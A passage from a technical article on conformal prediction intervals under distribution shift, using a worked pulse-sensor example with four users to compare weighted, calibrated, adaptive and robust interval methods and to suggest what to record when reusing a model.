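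The proof of the coverage guarantee assumes that P(Y|X) is unchanged and that the weights use the true density ratio. *KMM-CP* (2026) notes that when the weights are estimated, coverage depends on their accuracy. If P(Y|X) changes, the guarantee no longer holds, even with exact weights.

### Coverage for the four users

With a large calibration set of source users, the 95% interval in the pulse example is the prediction ± 1.96. The table shows how often this interval contains each new user's exertion. The last column assumes 1,000 calibration examples whose weights add up to their expected total of 1,000.

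| User | Ordinary interval | Weighted interval |
|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | Infinite for 57% of readings |
| B | 15% | 15% |
| C | 83% | 83% |
| D | 0.003% | Infinite for the same 57%, and nearly always wrong for the rest |

User B's residuals average 3, so an outcome falls within 1.96 of the prediction only if the noise is below −1.04, which happens 15% of the time. User C's residuals average zero but have a variance of 2. User D's residuals average −6.

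Weighting has no effect on B and C, because all their weights are 1. For A, it replaces more than half of a set of correct intervals with infinite ones. The weights usually add up to less than 1,000, which makes infinite intervals even more common.

### Why familiar inputs give no warning

A deep ensemble consists of several networks trained on the same data from different random starting points. Its intervals widen where the networks' predictions differ, which tends to happen far from the training data. B's readings are in the middle of the training data, where every network has learned something close to 2x + 1. The predictions barely differ, so the interval stays near ± 1.96 and covers 15% of outcomes. Training more networks would not help, because the training data includes no user with B's relationship.

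Warnings based on distance from the training inputs miss B's change for the same reason.

*Explanation Shift* (Mougan, Broelemann and colleagues, 2023) monitors how much each input contributes to a model's predictions. This can reveal changes that separate checks on each input miss. In one test, the correlation between two inputs rose from 0 to 0.2. The distribution of each input stayed the same, but the distribution of the contributions clearly changed. However, the contributions depend only on the model and the inputs, so they would look normal for B. The paper acknowledges that its method does not overcome the known limits on predicting a decline in a model's performance without labels.

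This can also happen with real data, as a drifting air-quality sensor shows. *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis, 2026) compared 12 interval methods on seven datasets. In one, a low-cost device on an Italian city street estimated carbon monoxide, and a reference analyser beside it supplied the true values. The models trained on data from before December 2004 and predicted winter levels, when the weather and the ageing of the sensor changed how its signals related to carbon monoxide. For each input, at most 1.6% of the winter values lay outside the training range.

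On held-out hours from before December, coverage was 93% to 97%. From December to March, monthly coverage was 77% to 84% for the deep ensemble and 69% to 74% for a Gaussian process. It was highest, at 86% to 93%, for conformalised quantile regression, which estimates the upper and lower limits directly and then adds a conformal margin.

The distribution of inputs also changed, although Lawal and colleagues treat this as a conditional shift. The weighted method's effective sample size fell from 579 to 33, which would not happen if only P(Y|X) had changed. Some of the lost coverage may therefore come from unfamiliar combinations of inputs. The weighted method returned infinite intervals for 68% of the winter hours and covered 95% of the others. That coverage is good, but the method's theory does not guarantee it if P(Y|X) has changed.

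Ensembles are more useful when the inputs are unfamiliar. In the benchmark's most severe shifts, most of which required extrapolation, the ensemble's intervals were usually wider where its errors were larger, with a median rank correlation of 0.65. The intervals were still too narrow, covering 60% of outcomes on average.

### Calibrating with target labels

The most direct remedy is to take the calibration examples from the target. A finite 95% interval requires at least 19 of them, and a finite 90% interval requires at least nine. At 95%, k is 0.95 × 20 = 19 when there are 19 examples, so the interval extends to the largest residual. If there are only 18, k is 0.95 × 19 = 18.05, which rounds up to 19 and exceeds the number of residuals.

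Nineteen labels is a bare minimum. Coverage averages 95% over all possible sets of 19 labels, but about one set in twenty produces an interval whose true coverage is below 85%. With 99 labels, about one set in twenty produces an interval whose true coverage is below about 91%.

Calibration makes an interval cover the true value as often as it should, but it does not improve the prediction. For user B, calibrating on 19 labels typically gives an interval of ± 4.8 around predictions that are still 3 too low. If the analyst first uses five other labels to correct the offset, the interval shrinks to about ± 2.3. The analyst should not reuse those five labels for calibration, because the correction was fitted to them and their residuals are therefore too small.

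For user C, a large calibration set gives an interval of ± 2.77, which covers 95% of outcomes overall, but 99% at a reading of 5, 78% at 7 and only 41% at 8. Correcting the slope first would even out the coverage across readings.

The calibration examples also have to match the intended use. If the intervals are for people the model has never seen, the analyst needs residuals from at least 19 people, not 19 residuals from one person. Lawal and colleagues tested a similar mistake when predicting how long aircraft engines would last. When they calibrated on other measurements from the training engines instead of on whole held-out engines, ordinary split conformal intervals became narrower, and their coverage on new engines fell from 96% to 90%.

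Even an interval calibrated on enough people can cover too few of one person's outcomes. If personal offsets again have a variance of 9, an interval of ± 6.2 covers 95% of outcomes across new wearers but only 58% for someone whose offset is 6.

*Conformal Calibration Transfer* (2026) replaces target labels with unlabelled pairs of observations of the same case in both settings. It uses the pairs to learn how to convert source inputs into target inputs, then calibrates on the converted labelled source examples. With paired readings from user D's sensor and an original one, a source example with a reading of 5 and an exertion of 11 would become one with a reading of 8 and the same exertion, which reveals the error of 6. For user B, both sensors would agree, so the conversion would change nothing and coverage would stay at 15%.

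### Adjusting as outcomes arrive

If the true outcome becomes known soon after each prediction, the analyst can widen the interval after a miss and narrow it slightly after a success. Gibbs and Candès introduced one such method, adaptive conformal inference, in 2021. In a simple version, each miss adds 0.19 to the half-width and each success subtracts 0.01. These adjustments balance when 5% of outcomes are misses, however P(Y|X) has changed.

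For user B, the half-width would start at 1.96 and settle around 4.6. It would reach 4, where coverage is 84%, after roughly 30 outcomes, and coverage would reach 90% after about 20 more. Larger steps would widen the interval faster but make it fluctuate more. The final interval is again wide and centered on an uncorrected prediction, although the first 30 outcomes would have been more than enough to estimate B's offset accurately.

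*Conformal Prediction for Distribution-to-Distribution Regression* (2026) describes handling slow drift by giving recent calibration residuals more weight than old ones. This suits a sensor that ages over months, but it is less suitable when someone replaces the sensor overnight, because the old residuals keep some influence until enough new ones arrive.

Both methods need a steady supply of outcomes, which a watch may never have. Lawal and colleagues leave open how few outcomes such methods need after a sudden change, and they recommend the air-quality data for finding out.

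### Allowing for a stated amount of change

Without target labels, the analyst cannot observe how P(Y|X) has changed, but can make the intervals wide enough for any change up to some limit. In *Not all distributional shifts are equal*, Ai and Ren (2024) weight the calibration residuals to correct for the observed shift in the inputs, then protect against the worst change in P(Y|X) within that limit.

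One way to set the limit, ρ, is by Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much one distribution differs from another. For two normal distributions with variance 1, it equals half the squared difference between their means. If an interval contains a share β of outcomes under the source relationship, its share z under the target relationship must satisfy

z ln(z/β) + (1 − z) ln((1 − z)/(1 − β)) ≤ ρ

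The analyst raises β until the smallest z that satisfies this is 95%. With ρ = 0.01, β has to be 97.5%.

The next table applies this to users who differ from the source only by a constant offset. It compares the half-width the method requires with the half-width that would be enough for that offset. The last column gives the smallest source calibration set that yields a finite interval.

| Offset | ρ | Half-width required | Half-width that would be enough | Calibration examples |
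|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.14 | 0.01 | 2.24 | 1.98 | 39 |
| 0.3 | 0.045 | 2.61 | 2.05 | 109 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 4.9 | 2.65 | 1.2 million |
| 3 (user B) | 4.5 | 13.5 | 4.6 | More than 10⁴⁰ |

The drawback is modest for small changes but becomes prohibitive for large ones, because the method must also allow for every other change with the same divergence. No limit ρ covers user C, because the divergence must stay below ρ at every reading, and C's grows without bound as the reading moves away from 5.

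In simulations with a true divergence of 0.01 and a coverage target of 90%, ordinary and weighted intervals both fell short of the target, while Ai and Ren's method came very close to it with ρ set to 0.01. An older method, which guards against the worst joint change in the inputs and their relationship to the outcome, often gave infinite intervals. The results were similar on two real regression problems, one of which had partly simulated outcomes. But the largest ρ in these experiments was 0.04, equivalent to an offset of 0.28 in the pulse example, so they do not show that the method works for a change as large as B's.

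Choosing ρ requires judgement. Ai and Ren suggest estimating it from a few target labels, or reporting results for a range of values so that users can see how much each level of protection widens the intervals. An analyst with 19 representative target labels could calibrate on them directly.

A different kind of limit suits offsets better. *Conformal Prediction under Lévy-Prokhorov Distribution Shifts* (Aolaritei, Jordan and colleagues, 2025) sets one limit on how far most cases may move and another on the share that may move any distance. With the same noise, user B's absolute residuals exceed a source user's by at most 3. Allowing a movement of 3 gives a half-width of 1.96 + 3 = 4.96, close to the 4.6 that B needs and far below 13.5. For user C, the analyst could allow a movement of 2 for most readings and any movement for the 4.6% that are more than 2 away from 5, which gives a half-width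 of about 4.8. In both cases, the analyst still has to know or guess how much movement to allow.

### Learning the change from several sources

Two recent methods use labelled data from several settings instead of a stated limit. Both assume that the target is a mixture of those settings in unknown proportions.

*Wasserstein-regularized Conformal Prediction under General Distribution Shift* (Xu, Xie and colleagues, 2025) bounds the difference between intended and actual coverage by √(2LW), where L is the highest density of the calibration residuals and W is the Wasserstein distance between the calibration and target residuals. W is at most the sum of two parts, one due to the shift in the inputs and the other due to the shift in the relationship between inputs and outcome. Importance weights remove the first part, and a penalty during training reduces the second.

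On six datasets, actual coverage differed from intended coverage by an average of 3.2%, and the intervals were 37% smaller than those of a method designed for the worst case. The bound is too loose to report as a measure of reliability. For an offset of 0.3, it allows a loss of 24 percentage points when the true loss is 1 point, and for user B it exceeds 100 points.

Prediction intervals can have good coverage on average but fail at particular inputs, as they did for user C. To address this, *Robust Conditional Conformal Prediction via Branched Normalizing Flow* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) trains a reversible transformation that makes data from different sources resemble the calibration data. The method converts a new input, computes an interval for the converted input and converts the interval back. If a source differed from the calibration data by an offset of 3, as B does, the transformation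 would have to subtract 3 from that source's outputs and add 3 back to the interval.

The tests used nine datasets, including traffic, bicycle rentals and hospital records, with three sources each and a target coverage of 90%. The measure was the largest departure from 90% in any slice containing at least a tenth of the test cases. The new method had the smallest departure of the six methods compared, but did not eliminate it. The basic version can produce large intervals because it has no information about which source a new case resembles and has to allow for all of them.

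Like Matsuno's method, neither would help B if no source user took the drug.

### What to record when a model is reused

A written record lets a later user check whether the reasons for trusting the model still hold. The example record below is for a watch maker who adds a personal offset to the pulse model.

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Source and target | 200 volunteers; everyone who buys the watch |
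| Assumption about P(Y\|X) | Wearers differ from the source line only by a constant |
| Labels that tested it | 25 treadmill measurements from each of 40 randomly chosen buyers: five to set the offset and 20 to test it |
| Results for each wearer | Mean residual, number of outcomes outside the 95% interval, and average interval width |
| Cases without a usable interval | Share of infinite intervals and, if the analyst used weights, the effective sample size |
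| Result that stops its use | For one wearer, at least four of 20 test outcomes outside the interval |

The assumption should be specific enough to test against data. For example, if wearers differ only by a constant, the residuals will have no slope. A statement like "the model transfers to new users" is too vague to check. The record should also state which labels were used to set the correction and which to test it.

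Coverage and the mean residual are best reported together, separately for each person or site. The mean residual shows that B's predictions are 3 too low on average, which suggests adding 3 to them. For C, the mean residual is near zero, and the errors show up only in the coverage. Interval width is also worth reporting, because an analyst can always reach 95% coverage by making the intervals too wide to be useful.

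The stopping rule depends on how many outcomes are available. Suppose the maker instead ships the model without personal offsets and stops using it for any wearer with at least two of the first five outcomes outside the interval. This rule would wrongly flag 2.3% of wearers whose intervals are correct. It would flag a wearer like B more than 99% of the time, but one like C only 19% of the time. Requiring at least four misses in 20 outcomes would flag a wearer like C 43% of the time and wrongly flag 1.6% of those with correct intervals. The maker should choose the rule before seeing any outcomes, because afterwards it is easy to explain away a bad result as an unusual wearer or a loose strap.
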